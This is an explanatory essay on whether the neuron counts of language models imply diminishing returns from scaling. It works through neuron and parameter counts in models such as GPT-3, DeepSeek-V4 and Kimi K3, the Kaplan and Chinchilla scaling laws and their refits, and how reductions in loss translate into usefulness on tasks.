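# Do the neuron counts of language models imply diminishing returns from scaling?

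## What is the argument, and what counts as a neuron?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2018, developers have improved them in large part by scaling, which means making the network bigger, training it on more text and using more computing power to train it. The network consists of simple units called artificial neurons and adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which set how strongly one part of the network affects another. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 300,000 neurons. One model from 2026 with a public design has about 250 million neurons and 2.8 trillion parameters.

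Numbers like these invite an argument about where scaling is heading. It has no canonical statement, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. Language models need a very large number of neurons to reach their present performance.
2. Each further gain in performance takes disproportionately more neurons than the gain before it.
3. So the utility of scaling will fall, and a developer who keeps adding neurons will get less and less for them.

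"Disproportionately" in step 2 means that each equal gain in performance requires more additional neurons than the last. Suppose every doubling of the neurons raised some test score by one point. Gaining a point would require 1 million more neurons for a model that starts with 1 million, and 64 million more for a model that starts with 64 million. Whether real models behave like this can be checked against scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to the performance of models of different sizes.

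One could object to the word "need" in step 1. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its predictions improve, so developers end up with a network that works but don't know how it works. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts. If they could see where a model stores a fact, or how it adds two numbers, they might discover that the information takes up more units than necessary, and they might then fit it into fewer. On this view, today's neuron counts are partly a result of how little anyone understands these networks.

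*Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead tries to explain why more neurons help. Animals with more neurons in the cerebral cortex tend to be cleverer, and AI models with more neurons tend to do better on benchmarks. Storing more patterns doesn't seem to be the reason, since someone who has practised on thousands of puzzles remembers more patterns than a genius who hasn't, yet the genius still does better. The author's best guess is that brains and models have more concepts to hold than neurons to hold them in. Several concepts then have to share a neuron, which loses some precision, and extra neurons reduce the sharing. That would explain why more neurons help, but not how much the next million would help, which is the subject of step 2.

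### One small layer

Neuron count and parameter count are related, as the post assumes, but they can diverge widely in a language model. A toy example shows why.

A model handles text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, which contains the neurons, works on each token's vector separately.

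Take a feed-forward layer with a width of 4 and 16 neurons, and let the vector for the current token be (1, 0, 2, −1). Each neuron has four incoming weights, one for each entry. A neuron with the incoming weights (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5) multiplies entry by entry and adds up: 0.5 + 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 2. It then applies an activation function, which in the simplest case turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the output is 2. That one number is everything the neuron outputs for this token. The neuron also has four outgoing weights, say (0, 0.3, −0.1, 0). Multiplied by 2 they give (0, 0.6, −0.2, 0), and the layer adds this to the vector. The other 15 neurons do the same with weights of their own. Leaving aside some rescaling and constant offsets, the whole layer is

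$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{16} f(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $w_i$ and $v_i$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $i$, and $f$ is the activation function.

Each neuron in this layer has 8 parameters, so the layer's 16 neurons have 128 in total. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a width of 12,288, and each of its neurons has 24,576 parameters. The attention parts add many parameters but, on this definition, no neurons.

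After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit per token. At a probability of one quarter, the loss would be two bits, so lower is better. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, but it doesn't assign a role to any particular neuron.

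The last term, feature, means a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a word being a surname. A neuron would match a feature if it output a large number exactly when the text was French, but often neurons and features don't match. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to and then scored the explanations. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The low scores are partly due to GPT-4, since human explanations did better. But OpenAI also suggests that many neurons may represent several distinct concepts at once, or concepts that people have no words for. Researchers call the first possibility superposition, in which a model stores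 more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Neurons can still be a meaningful unit to count. Many interpretability researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead, which represent a layer's activity as a few active features from a very large set. But Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as these features. Roughly, this means that explaining what the model computes takes no more active neurons than active features.

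Superposition is a problem for the reply, though. According to *Interpretability isn't free*, a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons already benefits from packing them together, so separating them while holding performance constant should require a larger model. Understanding the network would then increase the number of units rather than reduce it, as the reply proposed. I don't think this settles the question, because a researcher could use the larger model as a guide to the concepts and still run a small one.

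### Counting neurons in real models

A model's neuron count is its number of layers times the number of hidden units in each feed-forward layer. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers of 6,400 units, which gives the 307,200 above. GPT-3 has 96 layers of 49,152 units, or about 4.7 million neurons. Both models compute every neuron for every token.

Many newer models work differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, and the company describes the design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It is a mixture of experts: each feed-forward layer consists of many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and only a few of them run for a given token. V4-Pro has 61 layers with 385 experts each, and every expert has 3,072 neurons. One of the 385 runs for all tokens. From the other 384 a small router picks the 6 that best suit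 the current token (in the first three layers a fixed rule based on the token's identity does the picking). So the totals are

- all neurons: 61 × 385 × 3,072 = 72,145,920
- neurons active for one token: 61 × 7 × 3,072 = 1,311,744

Only 1.8% of the neurons run for any one token. The rest are still useful, because the next token may go to other experts, and DeepSeek balances the load during training so that every expert is used. Very roughly, the total number of neurons limits what the model can store, and the number that run per token limits how much computing it does for each token.

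The parameter count is a check on this sum. Each neuron in V4-Pro has two sets of incoming weights, one of which gates the other, and one set of outgoing weights, so it has 3 × 7,168 = 21,504 parameters. Multiplying by 72.1 million neurons gives 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly all of the 1.6 trillion that DeepSeek states.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, lists 93 layers, of which 92 have 896 routed experts and 2 shared ones, with 3,072 neurons per expert and 16 routed experts active per token. The remaining layer is an ordinary one with 33,792 units, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. That makes about 253.8 million neurons, with 5.1 million active, if the shared experts are as wide as the routed ones. (If they aren't, the total barely moves, but the active number could be off by a tenth or so.)

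| Model | Neurons | Active per token | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 307,200 | 307,200 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 4.7 million | 4.7 million | 175 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 22.6 million | 0.6 million | 284 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 72.1 million | 1.3 million | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 253.8 million | 5.1 million | 2.8 trillion |

V4-Pro has 15 times as many neurons as GPT-3 but runs fewer than a third as many for each token, as the active column shows. Kimi K3 runs only slightly more than GPT-3 did. The comparison is slightly inexact because a gated neuron does a bit more than a plain one. But anyone who says that present performance takes a very large number of neurons has to specify whether they mean total or active neurons, because nearly all of the growth among these models since 2020 is in the total.

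How much larger a model had to become for a given improvement also depends on whether one counts neurons or parameters. GPT-3 has 15 times as many neurons as GPT-2 XL but more than 100 times as many parameters. Widening a model of this older kind adds neurons and also gives each neuron more connections, so at a fixed depth the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of neurons. Adding experts of the same size raises both in proportion. Kimi K3 has 3.5 times as many neurons as V4-Pro but only 1.75 times as many parameters, because its routed experts work on a shortened vector of 3,584 numbers, half the full width, so each of their neurons has half as many connections as it would at full width.

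Outsiders can't do these sums for closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the number of layers or hidden units in their flagship models. Parameter counts aren't enough to work out the number of neurons. For example, Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters with 55 billion active, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), but many combinations of depth, width and expert size would produce those two figures.

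### Used, needed, and worth adding

The argument conflates three claims that need different evidence. One is that language models use many neurons, which is clear from their published designs, at least for the open models.

A published design can't establish that language models need many neurons, because a smaller network might do the same work. DeepSeek's own results give some reason to doubt that they do. The company compared V4-Flash with its older V3.2, both before the final stages of training. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active, against V3.2's 671 billion, with 37 billion active, yet it scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. DeepSeek credits the architecture, better data and improvements in training. So V3.2's size was not necessary for most of its scores, and DeepSeek showed this without a breakthrough in interpretability. But V4-Flash did worse on several tests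 of coding and mathematics, and the comparison doesn't show how much smaller a model could get.

The claim that adding neurons brings diminishing returns is about the rate of improvement, and it doesn't follow from either of the other two claims. A model might need all of its 72 million neurons, yet another 72 million could still help a great deal. Or it might need only a tenth of them, as suggested in the reply, and still improve just as slowly when more are added.

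The claim also doesn't specify how to measure returns. V4-Pro has about three times as many neurons as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek trained the two on similar amounts of text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the larger model scored 90.1 and the smaller one 88.7. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of facts, they scored 55.2 and 30.1. The gain on MMLU may be small because a score near 90 has little room to rise. Testing whether gains are shrinking requires at least three model sizes trained with the same recipe, and a measure on which scores still have room to rise.

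## How quickly do gains shrink as a language model grows?

Good models can gain only the last few points on an exam, so most scaling laws describe the loss instead of exam scores. Two scaling laws, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, have shaped the debate. Both measure a model's size in parameters rather than neurons.

### A straight line with falling returns

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. (Their count leaves out the table that turns tokens into vectors.) When a model had enough data and training time, its loss followed a power law:

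$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $L$ is the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), $N$ is the number of parameters, and $N_c$ is a constant of about 88 trillion that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The power 0.076 is the scaling exponent. Similar laws hold for the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The exponent for compute is 0.050 if the developer divides it optimally between model size and data.

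Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, which is 0.95, so every doubling takes 5% off the loss. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies by ten, this gives a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in it at the upper end. A straight line that keeps going down looks like steady progress, but each step to the right costs ten times as much as the step before. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

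| Parameters | Loss | Gain over the row above | Gain per million parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.016 | | |
| 10 million | 3.371 | 0.645 | 0.072 |
| 100 million | 2.830 | 0.541 | 0.0060 |
| 1 billion | 2.376 | 0.454 | 0.0005 |

The gains in the third column shrink slowly, but the gains per parameter in the last column fall by a factor of about 12 with each row, because the gain from one more parameter is proportional to $N^{-1.076}$.

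The gains would eventually shrink whatever the exponent. A loss can't go below zero, so the gains from all future parameters must add up to a finite amount. Step 2 of the argument therefore holds for the loss, but it would hold equally for a far better kind of network. The remaining question is how quickly the gains shrink.

The gain per parameter is a misleading measure of how quickly returns diminish, though. With an exponent of 1, doubling the model would halve the loss, which any developer would welcome. Yet the gain from one more parameter would fall fourfold with each doubling instead of about twofold, because most of the available improvement would already have been made. A more useful measure is how much a model has to grow to halve its loss, which is about 9,000-fold on Kaplan's formula.

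### The part no model can remove

Taken literally, Kaplan's formula lets the loss approach zero as the model grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't be right, because text is partly unpredictable. They left the minimum loss out of the formula because none of their models seemed to be getting near it.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models, with sizes from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

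$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss of a model that has only $N$ parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink. The fit gave $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $\alpha$ = 0.34 and $\beta$ = 0.28.

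A loss of 1.69 nats is what a predictor would have if, for each token, it had narrowed the choice to 5.4 equally likely candidates. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice on a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and people now use its name for the formula as well. For Chinchilla itself the formula gives

$$1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937$$

About 13% of the model's loss is reducible, and only a third of that is due to its limited size. Doubling the parameters on the same data would lower the loss by less than 0.02, and making the model infinitely large would lower it by 0.084.

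The data term also limits the gains from adding neurons alone. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla beat it on a large range of tests with the same training compute. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only about match Chinchilla. Gains therefore level off much sooner for a developer who adds only neurons than for one who also adds data. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that holding either model size or data fixed while increasing the other leads to diminishing returns.

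### Later corrections

The numbers in the Chinchilla formula were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication from the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, and found that the formula didn't fit them well. One reason was that the original paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other, which the original team confirmed, was that their fitting program stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up.

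The corrected values are $E$ = 1.82, $A$ = 482, $B$ = 2,085, $\alpha$ = 0.348 and $\beta$ = 0.366. The exponent for model size, $\alpha$, barely changed, but the exponent for data, $\beta$, and the floor, $E$, both rose a lot. With these values, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 rather than 0.25, which shows how uncertain the remaining room for improvement is. Nobody can measure $E$ directly, so it is estimated in the same fit as the other four values, by extending the curve to models that don't exist.

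A refit from August 2026 changes the form of the law. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a larger model gains equally from its size whether it has seen much data or little. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this assumption on two large sets of training runs and found that size and data help each other: increasing both lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. So they raised the sum of the size term and the data term to a power $k$ before adding the floor:

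$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^k$$

When $k$ = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The new version typically cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, mostly for models with either a lot of data or very little for their size. For runs well beyond the fitted range, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's runs but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other set.

Videau and colleagues also estimated the gain from extra parameters without assuming either formula. They compared the losses of neighbouring models in a set of 404, the largest of which had 6.4 billion parameters. The gain from one more parameter fell roughly as $N^{-1.3}$, so doubling a model's size cut that gain to about 40% of its earlier value. This result doesn't depend on the doubtful value of $E$, because a constant floor doesn't affect the differences between models. It also agrees with an exponent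 of about 0.3 for the loss itself.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the pitfalls of estimating scaling laws, still describes the Chinchilla method as widely used. The refits disagree about constants and extreme cases, but in all of them, scaling can't reduce the loss below a floor, and the loss above that floor shrinks more and more slowly.

### A million times the compute

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a gloomy conclusion from these laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). (Forethought researches the transition to advanced AI.) He starts from Kaplan's graph of loss against compute, where reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-1}$ in the graph's units. The formula gives nearly the same result, since with an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ times as much compute.

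Ord then defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but he points out that the powers they have in mind are rarely higher than 3. He thinks the scaling laws are impressively smooth but describe poor scaling. He doesn't conclude that scaling is a bad investment, since a small improvement in loss could still be worth a great deal.

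The millionfold figure for halving the loss assumes a formula without a floor. With a floor, no amount of compute could halve the loss of a model like Chinchilla, because half of its 1.94 is 0.97, which is below the irreducible loss of 1.69. On the original fit, the same is true of every model with a loss below 3.38, twice the irreducible loss.

Halving the reducible part is possible, and the cost follows from the two exponents. The best way to spend compute keeps the size term and the data term in a fixed proportion, so both have to halve:

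- halving $A/N^{0.34}$ takes $2^{1/0.34}$ = 7.7 times the parameters
- halving $B/D^{0.28}$ takes $2^{1/0.28}$ = 11.9 times the data

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it increases by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91. With the corrected exponents, the factors are 7.3 and 6.7, and compute increases by a factor of 49.

A factor of 49 or 91 is still a large increase in compute, but developers have made similar ones. According to Ord, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. On either version of the Chinchilla fit, an increase of that size removes about half of the reducible loss if the developer divides the compute well between model size and training data. On Kaplan's formula, it removes 19% of the total loss.

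Returns still diminish, because each 91-fold increase in compute halves the remaining reducible loss. The second increase therefore removes half as much loss as the first. A million times the compute removes about 88% of the reducible loss, and most of that reduction comes from the first 91-fold increase.

### Does Chinchilla make things worse?

Ord thinks the resources needed for a given accuracy grow faster than any fixed power of that accuracy, which is worse than Kaplan's 20th power. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted the lowest loss their models reached for each amount of compute, and on logarithmic axes the curve flattens slightly towards the right instead of staying straight.

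This is correct for the total loss, but a power law plus a floor also produces a flattening curve. The original Chinchilla exponents imply that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls with compute at a constant exponent of 0.154. At a total loss of 3, less than half of the loss is reducible, so the total falls as if the exponent were 0.067. The apparent exponent is 0.050 at a loss of 2.5 and 0.020 at Chinchilla's 1.94. With the floor subtracted, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, with a slope about three times as steep as Kaplan's.

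The slope at 2.5 equals Kaplan's exponent partly by luck, because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) makes a more careful comparison, using the Chinchilla formula to simulate the training runs that Kaplan's team would have seen, with the same small models and the same way of counting parameters. Fitting a law without a floor to those simulated runs gives roughly Kaplan's exponent for compute. So the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies mostly agree about how models behave. Their headline numbers differ because Kaplan's team used small models, left out the token table, which makes up a large share of a small model, and fitted a law without a floor.

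The floor may not explain the whole bend. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew more slowly with compute than a power law would predict, and their formula can't produce that slower growth.

The reducible loss is better than the total loss for forecasting returns, because the total loss penalises a model for the unpredictability of text. Even a perfect predictor would have an accuracy of only 1/1.69, or 0.59, on Ord's definition. But a forecast based on the reducible loss depends on the floor, $E$, and the two Chinchilla fits put it 0.12 apart, which is half of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the original fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that with enough compute, the loss gets so close to $E$ that it hardly matters how the developer divides the compute between model size and data.

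### Are neurons the right thing to count?

All of these formulas use parameter counts. Neuron counts could replace them only if the two always rose and fell together. Kaplan's team tested this directly by training models with nearly the same number of parameters but very different shapes. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the same shape as GPT-2 XL.

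With the then-standard four neurons per layer for each unit of width, the deep model has 307,200 neurons and the shallow one 102,912. If the loss depended on the number of neurons, the shallow model should have had a noticeably higher loss. Among models that keep the same proportions as they grow, one with a third of the neurons has about a fifth of the parameters, and Kaplan's formula would put its loss 13% higher.

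But doubling a model improves the loss by only 5%, so the 3% difference is worth as much as making the model about one and a half times as large. Shape matters little compared with the range of sizes that developers choose from, but a developer who ignored shape could waste a good part of a training budget.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu (2026) suggests why the effect is small. He refitted about 200 of the Chinchilla data points with separate terms for width and depth. Both affected the loss, which was lowest when the width was about 70 times the number of layers. But any ratio from 30 to 180 raised the loss by less than 5% of its reducible part. GPT-2 XL, with a ratio of 33, is just inside this range, while the six-layer model, at 715, is far outside it.

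### Two models, same size, half the neurons

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, bases a thought experiment on the same observation. Model B is twice as wide as model A and has a quarter of the layers. For example, A could have 48 layers and a width of 1,024, and B could have 12 layers and a width of 2,048.

Each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, of which 8 × width² belong to the neurons and the rest to attention. So

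- A has 12 × 48 × 1,024² = 604 million parameters and 48 × 4,096 = 196,608 neurons
- B has 12 × 12 × 2,048² = 604 million parameters and 12 × 8,192 = 98,304 neurons

B has half the neurons, but each has twice as many connections. (Katta counts one neuron per unit of width instead of four, which leaves the ratio unchanged.) If shape makes no difference, the two models reach the same loss even though one has twice as many neurons.

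Katta argues that this creates a problem for interpretability. Suppose that both models learn the same features, since they have the same data and the same loss. B then has to fit twice as many features into each neuron. Superposition allows this only if the features are sparse enough, meaning each is active on few enough tokens, because features that are active together interfere with one another. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models. So either superposition doesn't fully explain how models represent features, or the two models learn different features.

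The dilemma is weaker than it looks. The mathematics behind it limits how densely features can be packed, but A may be well below that limit, in which case B could pack them twice as densely. Equal losses also don't guarantee identical features, and the losses may not be quite equal, since the two shapes differ by a factor of 8 in their ratio of width to depth, while Liu's safe range spans only a factor of 6. Katta trained no models to check. But the simpler part of the argument doesn't depend on any theory of features. The number of neurons can halve while the number of parameters stays the same, and on the available evidence the loss then hardly changes.

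### Converting between width, neurons and parameters

Developers rarely change shape that drastically. They usually make a model larger by adding both width and layers, and neurons and parameters do have a fixed relationship when both grow together. Hoffmann and colleagues list the shapes of six of their models. From the model with 305 million parameters to the one with 6.8 billion, width grows 3.5 times and the number of parameters grows 22 times, as if parameters were proportional to width to the power 2.48. Starting from the smallest model, which has 73 million parameters, gives an exponent of 2.63.

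Take 2.52, which is between the two, and an exponent of 0.35 for the loss, which is the corrected Chinchilla value rounded. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to neurons times width, the number of neurons grows as width to the power 1.52. The size-dependent loss, the term $A/N^{\alpha}$, then halves as follows:

| Measure of size | Scaling exponent | Growth that halves the size-dependent loss | Growth from the 305-million to the 6.8-billion model |
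|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.88 | 2.2 times | 3.5 times |
| Neurons | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 7 times |
| Parameters | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 22 times |

The three rows describe the same improvement. The exponent for width is close to what others have measured directly. Liu's refit gives 0.98 ± 0.08, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites 0.91 for open-weight models. If width and depth grow in exact proportion and the exponent is one third, as Liu's theory of where these exponents come from predicts, the factors become 2, 4 and 8.

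Returns therefore look better when measured in neurons than in parameters, but they still diminish. For example, a model with 1 million neurons and a size-dependent loss of 0.2 would need another 2.3 million neurons to reach 0.1. It would then need another 7.6 million to reach 0.05, which is half the gain. Returns diminish faster here than on the imaginary test where every doubling added one point, because the gain per doubling also shrinks.

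The factor of 3.3 holds only for models that grow in this way. In a mixture of experts, neurons and parameters can grow in proportion. Halving the size-dependent loss would then take 7.2 times the neurons if the same law applied to the total size. It may well not apply, because Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams fitted their laws to models that run every neuron for every token. Hoffmann and colleagues mention an earlier study in which adding experts helped less in larger models, but they suspect the study understated the benefit because it trained all models on the same number of tokens. Applying the factor of 3.3 to the growth from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 would therefore be a guess.

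GPT-3 has no experts, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. By the original Chinchilla formula, about 0.06 of GPT-3's loss comes from its limited size. Doubling its neurons, with width and depth growing in the usual way, would remove about a third of that, or 0.02. If the scaling exponent were half as large, the doubling would remove 18% of the size-dependent loss, and if it were twice as large, 55%. GPT-3 would start with the same 4.7 million neurons in all three cases. The return on more neurons depends on the exponent and on how much size-dependent loss is left, and neither can be inferred from a neuron count.

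## Do smaller gains in prediction mean smaller gains in usefulness?

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss, but the people who use the model want code that runs or a contract without mistakes. Scaling is useful only if a lower loss makes the model succeed at more tasks and somebody values success at those tasks. Neither relationship has to be proportional, so usefulness can grow faster or slower than the loss falls.

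Take two imaginary tests whose scores depend on the loss $L$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{40(L - L_0)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve that passes 50% when the loss reaches $L_0$. Let $L_0$ be 2.00 for an easier test and 1.90 for a harder one, and let three rounds of scaling lower the loss, each by half as much as the round before:

| Loss | Fall in loss | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
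| 2.05 | | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1.95 | 0.10 | 88% | 12% |
| 1.90 | 0.05 | 98% | 50% |
| 1.875 | 0.025 | 99% | 73% |

Nearly all of the benefit on the easier test comes in the first round. On the harder test, the second round raises the score about three times as much as the first, even though it lowers the loss only half as much.

A model's value rises just as unevenly with its success rate. Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices. At 95% accuracy, and probably at 99%, an employee still has to recheck every invoice. If the company can drop that second check at 99.9%, most of the savings come from the last 0.9 points. For a tool that suggests films, the same gain would be worth almost nothing.

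### Small budgets catching up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that capabilities flatten along with the loss. They imagine a leading developer whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold every year and a "meek" one who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both start at $1,000. Both also benefit from cheaper chips, which give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make the same computing go 2.8 times as far. The loss follows a version of the Chinchilla formula for compute:

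$$L = 1.7 + 1070\, C^{-0.155}$$

$C$ is the effective training compute, and $1,000 buys $10^{20}$ operations at the start. Putting in the growth rates gives:

| Years from the start | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the other developer by a growing amount, because both losses approach the same floor and the leader gets close to it first. (By year 20 the leader would be spending over $100 trillion on one model, so the last row only shows the formula's long-run trend.) With the smaller exponent from Kaplan's team, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

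A shrinking gap in loss matters only if the gap in capability shrinks too. Gundlach and colleagues estimated models' loss from their size and training data, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On this curve, the leader's advantage in score first grows and then disappears, much like its advantage in loss. They also considered tasks that require several correct answers in a row, where the chance of success is the score raised to the power of the number of answers. The leader stays ahead for longer on these tasks.

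Their third measure is how much text an ideal judge needs to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. This is about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. The models become harder to tell apart, but a judge who can use all the information in the text can still easily detect a gap of 0.09.

The meek developer has a fixed budget rather than a fixed model size, which limits what the argument shows about neuron counts. After ten years of cheaper chips, $1,000 buys 29 times as many operations, and some of them can go into a larger model. The historical data that Gundlach and colleagues collected show different trends depending on whether price or size is held fixed. Models at a fixed price of $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models. But when they compared open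 models by parameter count, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They call the data inconclusive, partly because developers now train small models for longer or train them to imitate large ones.

They also describe ways the argument could fail. It assumes that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text, but developers increasingly train models on tasks and on model-written text. A tiny difference in average loss can also accompany a large difference in ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1/150 to 1. Its loss on those tokens falls by 5 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats.

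### The reception of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the best-known case of a very large model that seemed to disappoint. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord says it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. He recalls press reports that OpenAI was disappointed with the results and that the model did worse than expected at quite a few things. OpenAI launched it quietly, said it wasn't a frontier model, and announced about a month later that it would withdraw the model. GPT-4 had improved so much on earlier models that researchers needed new benchmarks to measure it. Ord infers that the gains from scaling began to shrink somewhere between the two models, though he adds that performance is hard to measure and that some people found GPT-4.5 impressive.

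On the original Chinchilla exponents, a tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, compared with about half for the 70-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under this scaling law, the model's launch would therefore have been less dramatic than GPT-4's even if nothing had gone wrong. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggests that developers may also have been running out of good text. If so, the shortage of data would have limited the gain, and the result would be little evidence about the value of neurons. A company can also withdraw a model because it costs too much to run, which would be evidence of poor financial returns but not of a failure to become more capable.

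### Errors that compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the opposite case. Most benchmarks ask short questions, while much of the work that people might pay an AI to do consists of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task, then it completes a task of $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to one half and solving for $H$ gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

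$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At an accuracy of 99% per step, $H$ is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Length completed half the time | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | | 34 steps | |
| 99% | 1 point | 69 steps | 35 steps |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.75% | 0.25 points | 277 steps | 139 steps |

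The gains in accuracy halve from row to row while the gains in length double. When accuracy is high, the length $H$ is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. On a short test, a model that went from 99% to 99.75% would seem to have barely improved, but it could finish tasks four times as long.

But the table relates task length to accuracy, not to the number of neurons or parameters. Nobody has established how the error rate per step depends on model size. As a rough guess, suppose it falls in proportion to the size-dependent loss from the previous section. Each doubling of the task length would then take 7.2 times the parameters, or 3.3 times the neurons in a model that grows in the usual way. A model with 1 million neurons that manages 69 steps would need another 2.3 million neurons to manage 69 more, a gain of about 30 steps per million added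 neurons. The next 138 steps would take a further 7.6 million neurons, a gain of about 18 steps per million. Under these assumptions, the returns in task length still diminish, but much more slowly than the returns in loss.

### A running total

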